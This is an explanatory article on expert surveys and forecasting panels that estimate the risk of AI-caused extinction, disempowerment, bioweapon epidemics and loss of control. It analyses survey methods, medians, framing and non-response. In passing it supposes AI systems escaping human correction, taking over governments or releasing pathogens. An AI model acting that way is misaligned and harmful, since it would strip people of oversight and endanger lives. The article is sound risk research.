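# What experts say about existential, biological and loss-of-control risks from AI, and who holds these views

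## The surveys, the statements and the terms needed to read them

In expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) risk, people with relevant knowledge estimate how likely advanced AI is to lead to human extinction, an epidemic that AI helped somebody to start, or AI systems that nobody can stop. These surveys date back to the 1970s, but most of the evidence is from 2022 or later, and the answers differ widely. In February 2026, 59 leaders in work on AI safety and other existential risks gave a median (the middle answer, with half the group higher and half lower) of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% when published AI researchers answered a similar question with no date attached.

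The missing date makes the gap harder to explain. Anything that happens before 2100 also happens eventually, so an undated probability should be at least as high as a dated one. Another difference in wording could explain some of the gap. The safety leaders' question did not mention AI, so strictly it covered nuclear war and every other cause, while the researchers' question covered only AI. That probably accounts for little of the difference, since people who work on AI safety tend to regard AI as the largest risk of this kind. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI progressed quickly in that time. The remaining explanation is whom the organisers invited and who chose to answer.

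### Three outcomes that overlap

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. Such a loss could occur even in a world where billions of people live comfortably, if AI systems make every important decision and nobody can reverse the arrangement. Participants in forecasting studies often estimate the risk of a global catastrophe instead, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, which humanity could survive and perhaps recover from.

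An AI-enabled biological catastrophe is a human-caused epidemic that AI made more likely by advising on or doing laboratory work that once needed trained people. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct or stop the systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, defines loss of control similarly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

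Loss of control is a way for things to go wrong, while existential catastrophe is an outcome, so one event can fall under several headings. An AI system that escaped control might release a pathogen and kill everyone, which would count as a loss of control, a biological catastrophe and an existential one. A terrorist could also start an epidemic with a chatbot's help and kill a million people. If the chatbot followed instructions throughout and humanity recovered, that would count only as a biological catastrophe. Adding up estimates for the three headings would therefore count some futures more than once. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which they asked experts to rate 24 AI risks. They acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under two of them, one for weapons and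 cyberattacks and another for dangerous capabilities.

### Four ways of collecting expert opinion

A mass survey sends a questionnaire to everyone in a defined profession. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before in one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. With that many respondents, researchers can split the sample at random and word the same question differently for each group, which is the cleanest test for a framing effect (a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content). The effect can be large. Respondents who named the year by which machines would have an even chance of outdoing human workers at every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away.

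A mass survey is good evidence of what a profession thinks when asked without warning, but much weaker evidence of why. Most of the people invited did not reply, so the results may have non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. The respondents' expertise is also in building AI, which Grace and colleagues distinguish from skill at forecasting.

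A forecasting panel involves far fewer people and requires much more work from each. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the tournament brought together domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of a subject, and superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. Participants explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

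A panel has the advantage that the same people forecast both 2100 and the next year, so researchers can check their short-range answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It is unclear how much this result tells us about forecasts for 2100. The tournament's journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

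A Delphi study also lets participants learn from each other, but anonymously and in rounds. Saeri and colleagues collected ratings and reasons from 272 experts in September 2025. In October and again in November, they showed the panel how everyone had answered and why, without names, and let each person revise their answers. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior participant, and the rounds remove disagreements that come from misreading a definition, so any disagreement that remains is more likely to be real.

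But the method does not correct for who is on the panel. The participants specialised in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves through a public form. Each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and they may worry more about those risks than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues describe the panel's probabilities as summaries of belief and warn that tested forecasters might be better calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely would happen closer to 10% of the time.

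The two best-known public statements on AI risk date from the spring of 2023. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Signatories do not give a probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can sincerely sign the same statement. The lists of signatures also omit everyone who read the text and declined, so they do not show what share of readers signed. Unlike an anonymous survey, they let readers look up who the signatories are and what they have to gain or lose.

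### From the first polls to the panels of 2026

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) trace such surveys back to 1973, when the AI researcher Donald Michie reported on a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Michie asked them about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered the question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

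The later surveys built directly on Müller and Bostrom's own poll, from 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a system that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They told respondents to assume such a system would exist at some point, and asked them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They sent the questionnaire to four groups.

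| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
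| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

The overall figure of 18% depends heavily on the mix of groups. People who had attended a conference on general AI supplied 42% of the replies and gave a probability three times as high as the most-cited authors did. This is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from how people entered the group rather than from what the group learned. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted these conferences, so the attendees knew who was asking.

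Some sceptics declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out whether Dreyfus was typical of the people who had not answered, Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 of them and urged them to respond. Three did, and their dates for human-level AI did not suggest that non-respondents expected it later than the people who had answered. Three replies are too few to settle the matter, and the comparison did not cover views on how dangerous AI would be.

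AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, first used this approach in 2016, when it surveyed researchers at two leading machine learning conferences. It repeated the survey in 2022 and, on a much larger scale, in 2023. The 2022 persuasion tournament added tested forecasters and prolonged debate. The two public statements followed in 2023. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of biological risk. That November it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it announced in *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The panel answers new questions periodically, so it can track how opinion shifts as AI changes, which a single survey cannot do. The survey of safety leaders came in February 2026. The panel's ninth round, on catastrophic risk, ran in May and June, and the Delphi results appeared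 in June.

### Median and mean

Suppose seven people estimate the chance of some catastrophe and answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 75%. The median is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by seven, or about 16%, and five of the seven people gave less than that. If the most worried person moved from 75% to 99%, the mean would rise to nearly 20% and the median would stay at 5%.

Answers about extinction tend to have this lopsided shape because nobody can answer below zero and there is plenty of room above 5%. Predicted dates are skewed in the same way. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which human-level AI would have an even chance of existing, respondents could pick any year up to 5000. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

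The median describes a typical respondent, and a few careless or extreme answers barely change it. The mean gives each of the seven respondents equal weight, which makes sense if you have no idea who is right. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention therefore has a reason to look at the mean, even though one or two people may largely determine it. A headline can mislead by comparing the median of one study with the mean of another. The 18% in Müller and Bostrom's poll and the catastrophe probabilities in the Delphi study are means, while the 5% and 25% from the start of this section are medians.

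### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens first. Müller and Bostrom's question about outcomes was conditional on human-level AI, so a respondent who thought such AI was almost impossible could still give an outcome a high probability.

The LEAP panel's ninth round, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), shows how much a condition can matter. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100, with more than 10% of humanity dead within five years. If AI in 2030 was still only a capable assistant to human workers, their median was 2%. If AI in 2030 matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, it was 10%. To get from there to an overall probability, a forecaster has to say how likely each world is:

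P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe given rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe given slow)

If these were the only two possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would put the risk at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. Someone who gave it a 75% chance would put the risk at 8%. The second estimate is double the first, even though both people agree on how dangerous each possibility would be.

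The sum works for one person's probabilities but generally not for a group's medians, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. The gap between 2% and 10% also may not be due to faster progress alone. A world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition between states, and the Forecasting Research Institute says only that such comparisons partially identify the added risk.

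The condition in a conditional forecast is sometimes met. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected that to take until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, soon after they answered. Taken literally, their estimates then implied a yearly risk of 1.5%. They might reasonably have rejected that figure, because the early result is also some evidence that the test measures less than they had assumed.

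### "p(doom)"

In conversation, people usually drop most of this detail and speak of "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The term probably began in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry about AI, and spread widely in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. Published values range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

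LeCun and Yudkowsky plainly disagree, but many of the estimates between theirs may not answer the same question. People may be estimating the chance of extinction or of any permanent loss of human control, over the next decade or the century, and many name no date. Some assume that superintelligent AI will exist, while others include the chance that nobody builds it. The choice of outcome alone can more than double the estimate. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 20%, and the chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at close to 50%.

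Even when the outcome is defined, a speaker can report either their own judgement or one adjusted for what other informed people think. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has given both. He put the probability at more than 50% as his independent impression and at 10% to 20% all things considered.

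## Extinction or permanent disempowerment: what AI researchers estimate

Most of the evidence on AI researchers' estimates of existential risk comes from one series of surveys, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest results are in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that researchers again expect advanced AI earlier than they did before. The 2023 survey had more respondents (2,778), and Grace and colleagues published the full account in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Its median respondent put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

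These figures are strong evidence that many published AI researchers take the risk seriously. They are weaker evidence that the typical researcher would put it at 5%, mainly because 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not answer.

### What counts as disempowerment

The definition of existential catastrophe covers both extinction and disempowerment. Extinction is easy to identify, but judging disempowerment requires deciding whether people could ever regain their power and how much of it they have lost. AI Impacts asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so disempowerment counts only if it is about as permanent and severe as extinction. This excludes a worldwide dictatorship that people overthrow after a century, because it isn't permanent, and one country's permanent loss of independence, because it isn't severe enough.

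A comfortable world in which AI systems make every important decision is harder to classify. Suppose that in 2150 AI systems run every government, company and army. Nine billion people are healthy and well housed, and they still hold elections, but the results have no effect. This is a catastrophe only if people could not take back control however much they wanted to, because the definition concerns power, not welfare. If they could overrule the AI systems but prefer not to, they have delegated their power and still hold it. There is also a practical reason to count the loss of control as a catastrophe, which is that people would stay comfortable only as long as the AI systems kept providing for them, and could do nothing if that changed.

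Survey respondents may have interpreted "severe" differently. It can mean that people have lost almost all their power, or that their lives have become terrible. A respondent who read it the second way would not count a future in which people live comfortably but have almost no power, so two researchers who expect exactly the same future could give very different probabilities.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, survey leader Katja Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Grace sees some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents wrote in about other outcomes. Extinction alone can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment, so the 5% is best read as an upper limit on the typical respondent's estimate for extinction. Headlines can omit this distinction, as in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’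 would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*.

### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey

AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in one journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of these researchers, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Because the organisers wrote to everyone they could find from a fixed set of venues, they could not select people for their views.

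The questionnaire took about 16 minutes, and respondents could take $50 or have it donated to charity. According to Grace and colleagues, the organisers first ran a pilot, offering the money to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. Payment also gives people with no interest in the future of AI a reason to respond.

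The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, though it showed some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to past surveys, so recipients could have found out more. The vague wording matters because people who choose to engage with a topic can have very different views on it from those who don't. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience of an event at Harvard University answered nearly the same question, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI Impacts' respondents. Self-selection probably does not explain the whole difference, since the event's organisers had changed the question's wording slightly and AI had advanced for more than two years in between.

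Everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. The first was a general question about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a more demanding definition than Müller and Bostrom's. As in their question, respondents assumed that such machines would exist and divided 100% among five outcomes. Near the end of the survey, each respondent received one of three versions of a more direct question, chosen at random. In all three, respondents estimated the probability of something "causing" extinction or disempowerment, in the words quoted earlier, but the versions differed in the cause or the time limit.

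| Question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question: "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Cause: "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Cause: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Cause: "future AI advances", with the limit "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean was 9% on the general question and 16.2% on the undated question about AI advances. The mean may have been lower on the general question because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so giving the worst outcome a larger share meant giving the other four less.

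The medians are less informative than they look because respondents evidently preferred round numbers. On the undated question, at least half answered 5% or lower and 47% answered 10% or higher, so no more than about 3% answered in between. A small shift in opinion can therefore move the median from 5% to 10%. That is roughly what happened with the version about inability to control AI, where the median was twice as high but the share answering 10% or higher rose by only four percentage points. This share is a better guide to differences between questions than the median is.

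Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of the 671 respondents asked a separate question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. So a good number of researchers seem to think that the risk is real but that the public worries for the wrong reasons.

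### Changes since 2016

The median probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers became somewhat less worried on this measure. The mean probability they gave an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047. The drop in worry is surprising, since less time to prepare might mean more danger.

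Some of the fall may not be real, because only 73% of the people who started the 2022 survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023. If those who dropped out in 2022 were less worried than those who continued, the 2022 figures were too high. AI Impacts also widened the survey from two conferences to six venues, but this probably mattered little, since respondents from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else in 2023. The medians for two of the direct questions were the same in both years, at 5% for the undated version and 10% for the version about inability to control AI, although only 149 and 162 people answered them in 2022.

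In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the same two conferences, using the same five outcomes. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability these researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, rather than 5%.

All these answers are now several years old, and there are signs that researchers have become more cautious since. In a new survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked what rate of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose something slower than the current speed and 39% something faster. Both questions were about the preferred speed of development, not the level of risk, and they differ too much to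 measure how far opinion has moved.

### Skipped questions

One version of the question got only 655 answers from the survey's 2,778 respondents because most of them were shown one of the other two versions instead. The three versions together collected 2,637 answers, which is 95% of all respondents. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most-skipped question, about when AI could fully automate the job of an AI researcher, was still answered by 90%.

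AI Impacts also works out how much the few missing answers could have skewed the median. If the people who dropped out before the end were the least worried 5%, and those who skipped the extinction question were the least worried 5% of the rest, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, and their reasons are harder to dismiss. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If all 492 felt the same way and would have answered below 10%, including them would lower the share at or above 10% on the undated question from 47% to 40%. That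 drop is noticeable but leaves the result largely intact. This case is also unlikely, because people could see only three pages without answering anything, and only the third mentions human extinction.

### Wording

Dietterich also complains that the questions plant the idea of an existential threat, partly because respondents must assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The general question contains this assumption, but the three direct questions do not. If the assumption inflated the answers, the general question should have produced the highest ones, but it produced the lowest. This is only a partial test, because everyone saw the general question first and may have carried the assumption over to the direct question that followed.

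The answers to different versions of the direct question are not entirely consistent either. Estimates were slightly higher for a catastrophe caused by humanity failing to control AI than for one caused by AI advances in general, even though the first is only one of several ways the second could happen. Naming a specific cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The effect is small, and the objection would be weak if these were the only framing effects on record.

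Karger and colleagues found a much larger wording effect. They gave a group of college graduates some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts has never tried this version on AI researchers. Its four questions got similar answers, which shows that modest changes in wording make little difference, but not that this larger change would. Researchers who use probabilities in their work are probably less affected by wording than the general public, but nobody has tested this.

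Other answers in the survey give reason to doubt that respondents had a worked-out view of the future. The median respondent thought there was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession two years after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that this makes little sense, since such machines would by definition already beat people at everything. Respondents also gave an even chance that machines could do all human tasks by 2047 and all human occupations by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain this gap of nearly 70 years, and that such framing effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts. The inconsistencies suggest treating the 5% figure as a rough expression of concern, though they don't show that it is too high or too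 low. It would be a mistake to base a cost-benefit calculation on the difference between 5% and 3%.

### Whether 5% means 5%

Perhaps people who say 5% mean something like "almost certainly not, but I can't rule it out". Few people have any practice with probabilities as small as one in ten thousand, and people tend to give whole numbers when they answer in percentages.

AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would naturally round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. It also points out that nearly half of the respondents gave 10% or more, and some gave far more. If people who answered 5% really meant a minuscule number, then either those who answered 10% or 50% were confused too, or, strangely, many respondents see a large risk, many see practically none, and hardly any are in between.

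The second argument is stronger than the first, because people with no settled view may well pick a small round number that sounds cautious, such as 5%. The bunching of answers at 5% and 10% fits that explanation, but the 47% who answered 10% or higher on the undated question are much harder to explain this way. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the median than on the finding that many researchers see a serious risk.

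### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with options from "very little" to "a great deal". The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% among those who chose one of the two lowest options, meaning they had discussed the subject a few times at most, and 9% among those who chose one of the two highest.

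There is good evidence that the headline result does not depend on a high response rate among AI safety enthusiasts. AI Impacts accepts that such people are probably more likely to respond, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about the subject a great deal. Even if all of them had given a probability of at least 10% on the undated question, removing them would only lower the share of respondents who did so from 47% to 41%.

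The result does not address the opposite problem of people skipping the survey because they find the subject silly. It also complicates using the survey as evidence about the risk itself, because respondents who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines are giving first impressions, and many first impressions may share the same mistakes.

The 9% could mean that thinking about the risk makes people more worried or, as Grace and colleagues point out, that worry makes people think about it more. The survey cannot separate the two. One table in their article shows a far larger difference on the general question, but it seems to contain a mistake. It reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Another table puts the median answer of those who had thought more at 5%, which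 is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. Grace and colleagues probably swapped the 71% with the 41% listed for extremely good outcomes, in which case the real comparison is 41% with 34%.

### The 85% who did not reply

A response rate of 15% is not unusual, though that does not rule out non-response bias. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues got only 4% in a larger survey of AI researchers.

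The organisers checked for non-response bias by looking up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these imbalances should not matter much. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both industry and academia, and 59% of highly cited researchers gave it at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Respondents who had studied in Asia had a higher median, 10%, so a survey with more of them might have found slightly more concern. Respondents with at least 20 years in their field were less worried, and 48% of them gave it at least a 5% chance. These checks can't rule out that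 people who replied held different views from people of the same age, country and employer who didn't.

A simple calculation shows how much such a difference could matter:

share of everyone reached = 0.15 × share of respondents + 0.85 × share of non-respondents

In the worst case for the survey, every non-respondent would have answered below 10%. The 38% to 51% of respondents who answered 10% or more would then make up 6% to 8% of everyone reached. Less extreme assumptions give results in between.

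| Assumption about the people who did not reply | Share of everyone reached who would give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| They would have answered like the respondents | 38% to 51% |
| One in ten stayed away because they dismiss the risk, and the rest resemble the respondents | 35% to 47% |
| They are half as likely as respondents to give at least 10% | 22% to 29% |
| All of them would have answered below 10% | 6% to 8% |

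Even in the last row, slightly more than 1,000 people who had recently published at a leading AI venue gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The number can't be lower, whatever the non-respondents think. That is enough to refute the claims that nobody who works in AI worries about existential catastrophe and that only a handful of well-known figures do.

The worst case is also very unlikely, because it requires about 15,700 people to agree in a profession where those who did reply disagreed widely. Around 15,200 of them never opened the questionnaire, so they decided not to take part based on an email that did not mention risk. Most were probably busy or ignore surveys in general. The only direct evidence of their motives comes from 2024, when AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had not taken part. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted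 to prevent certain consequences of such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from systemic problems. Grace takes this to mean that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, as the second row of the table assumes, and considers even that unlikely. Twelve replies are too few to support a precise figure, but they don't suggest a mass boycott.

The median is much more sensitive to non-response than the figure of 1,000 people. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. For the median of everyone reached to be at least 5%, about 49% of non-respondents would have to give that answer too. If their share were ten percentage points lower than the respondents' share, which would not be surprising, the median would fall below 5%. It might then be 2% or 3%, close to what Zhang and colleagues found in 2019.

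## Death of a tenth of humanity: what domain experts and tested forecasters predict

Unlike the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys, members of forecasting panels often estimate the risk of a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In 2022 the median AI expert on one panel gave a 12% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. In 2026 the median expert on a larger panel gave 5%. Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress in recent years, which is a reason to raise the lowest estimate somewhat, but their record is weak evidence about which estimate is most accurate.

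With about eight billion people alive, a global catastrophe means more than 800 million deaths. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the 2022 results, says it is unclear whether any event in recorded history would qualify. Unlike disempowerment, a global catastrophe is something people could check by counting deaths.

The definition also leaves out part of what AI Impacts asked about. If AI systems took over every government without killing anyone, that would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one, and the reverse would be true if AI started a war that killed a billion people and the survivors recovered. Either kind of catastrophe could therefore be the more probable. But a consistent forecaster should give extinction a lower probability than global catastrophe, because extinction would almost always involve a global catastrophe on the way (the exception is a very slow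 decline).

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts from several fields. Only about 30 AI experts answered the questions about AI, so the 12% is the median answer of a very small group.

Participants argued in teams for four months, and each team wrote up the main reasons behind its members' forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

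Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The hope is that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at forecasting events. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports some evidence of such a link over short periods but says it is unclear whether it holds over long ones.

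The tournament counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. These were the median probabilities that AI would cause each outcome:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
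| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is between five and six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction is about eight times as high. Some of this gap may have little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that domain experts gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with 9% for superforecasters, and that experts were also more worried about most of the individual risks. Experts may be more worried because they know more about the dangers they study, or because people who already worry about a danger are more likely to choose to study it.

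### Why four months of argument did not settle it

The organisers had hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce an agreed answer, but the groups remained far apart. A later project by the same institute brought together AI sceptics and worried participants, with much the same result.

Much of the argument was about logistics. Participants who thought the risk was low said killing everyone would be extremely hard, people would defend themselves, and an AI system would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Those who thought the risk was high said AI could use pathogens, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and might only need to succeed once. Some participants also expected governments to keep AI out of critical systems because of the danger, while others expected people to hand those systems over because AI would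 run them much more efficiently.

The point about remote places is a good argument against extinction but a poor one against global catastrophe, since an attack that reached only large cities could kill a tenth of humanity. The medians partly fit this, as the superforecasters' figure for extinction was less than a fifth of their figure for catastrophe, and the experts' was a quarter. But most of the disagreement between the two groups was already present in their forecasts for catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors can't be the main reason they disagree.

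Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive may also explain some of the disagreement. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the economy as much, would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the median forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Without it, their medians for extinction from AI had been 0.225% and 2%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, which suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about how dangerous AGI would be rather than whether it would come.

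The follow-up question did not require that AI cause the extinction, which weakens this evidence. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Some of them may have repeated their earlier answer, in which case the rise from 0.225% to 1% would not be due to AGI.

Reciprocal scoring gives some support to the lower estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best scores, the median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82%, and among the best fifth of AI experts it was 3%, far below the 12% for all AI experts. But that group of experts had only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting each other's forecasts, while the two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community who discuss forecasts together a lot, so they may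 have scored well because they knew what their friends would say.

Superforecasters still thought AI was an important risk. They considered nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Although superforecasters and domain experts differed by a factor of five in their estimates of the risk from AI, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks.

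### The panel of 2026

The 2022 figures predate ChatGPT, and the best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its experts come from a wider range of professions than the 30 AI experts in the tournament. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The same questions were also answered by 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 completed both the first wave in 2025 and the eighth in spring 2026.

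A single median leaves out a lot of uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' early forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty each expert expressed.

In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe in a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030 and in one where it progresses rapidly. They also gave a forecast with no assumption about progress, which appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The medians for experts were:

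| Assumption about AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

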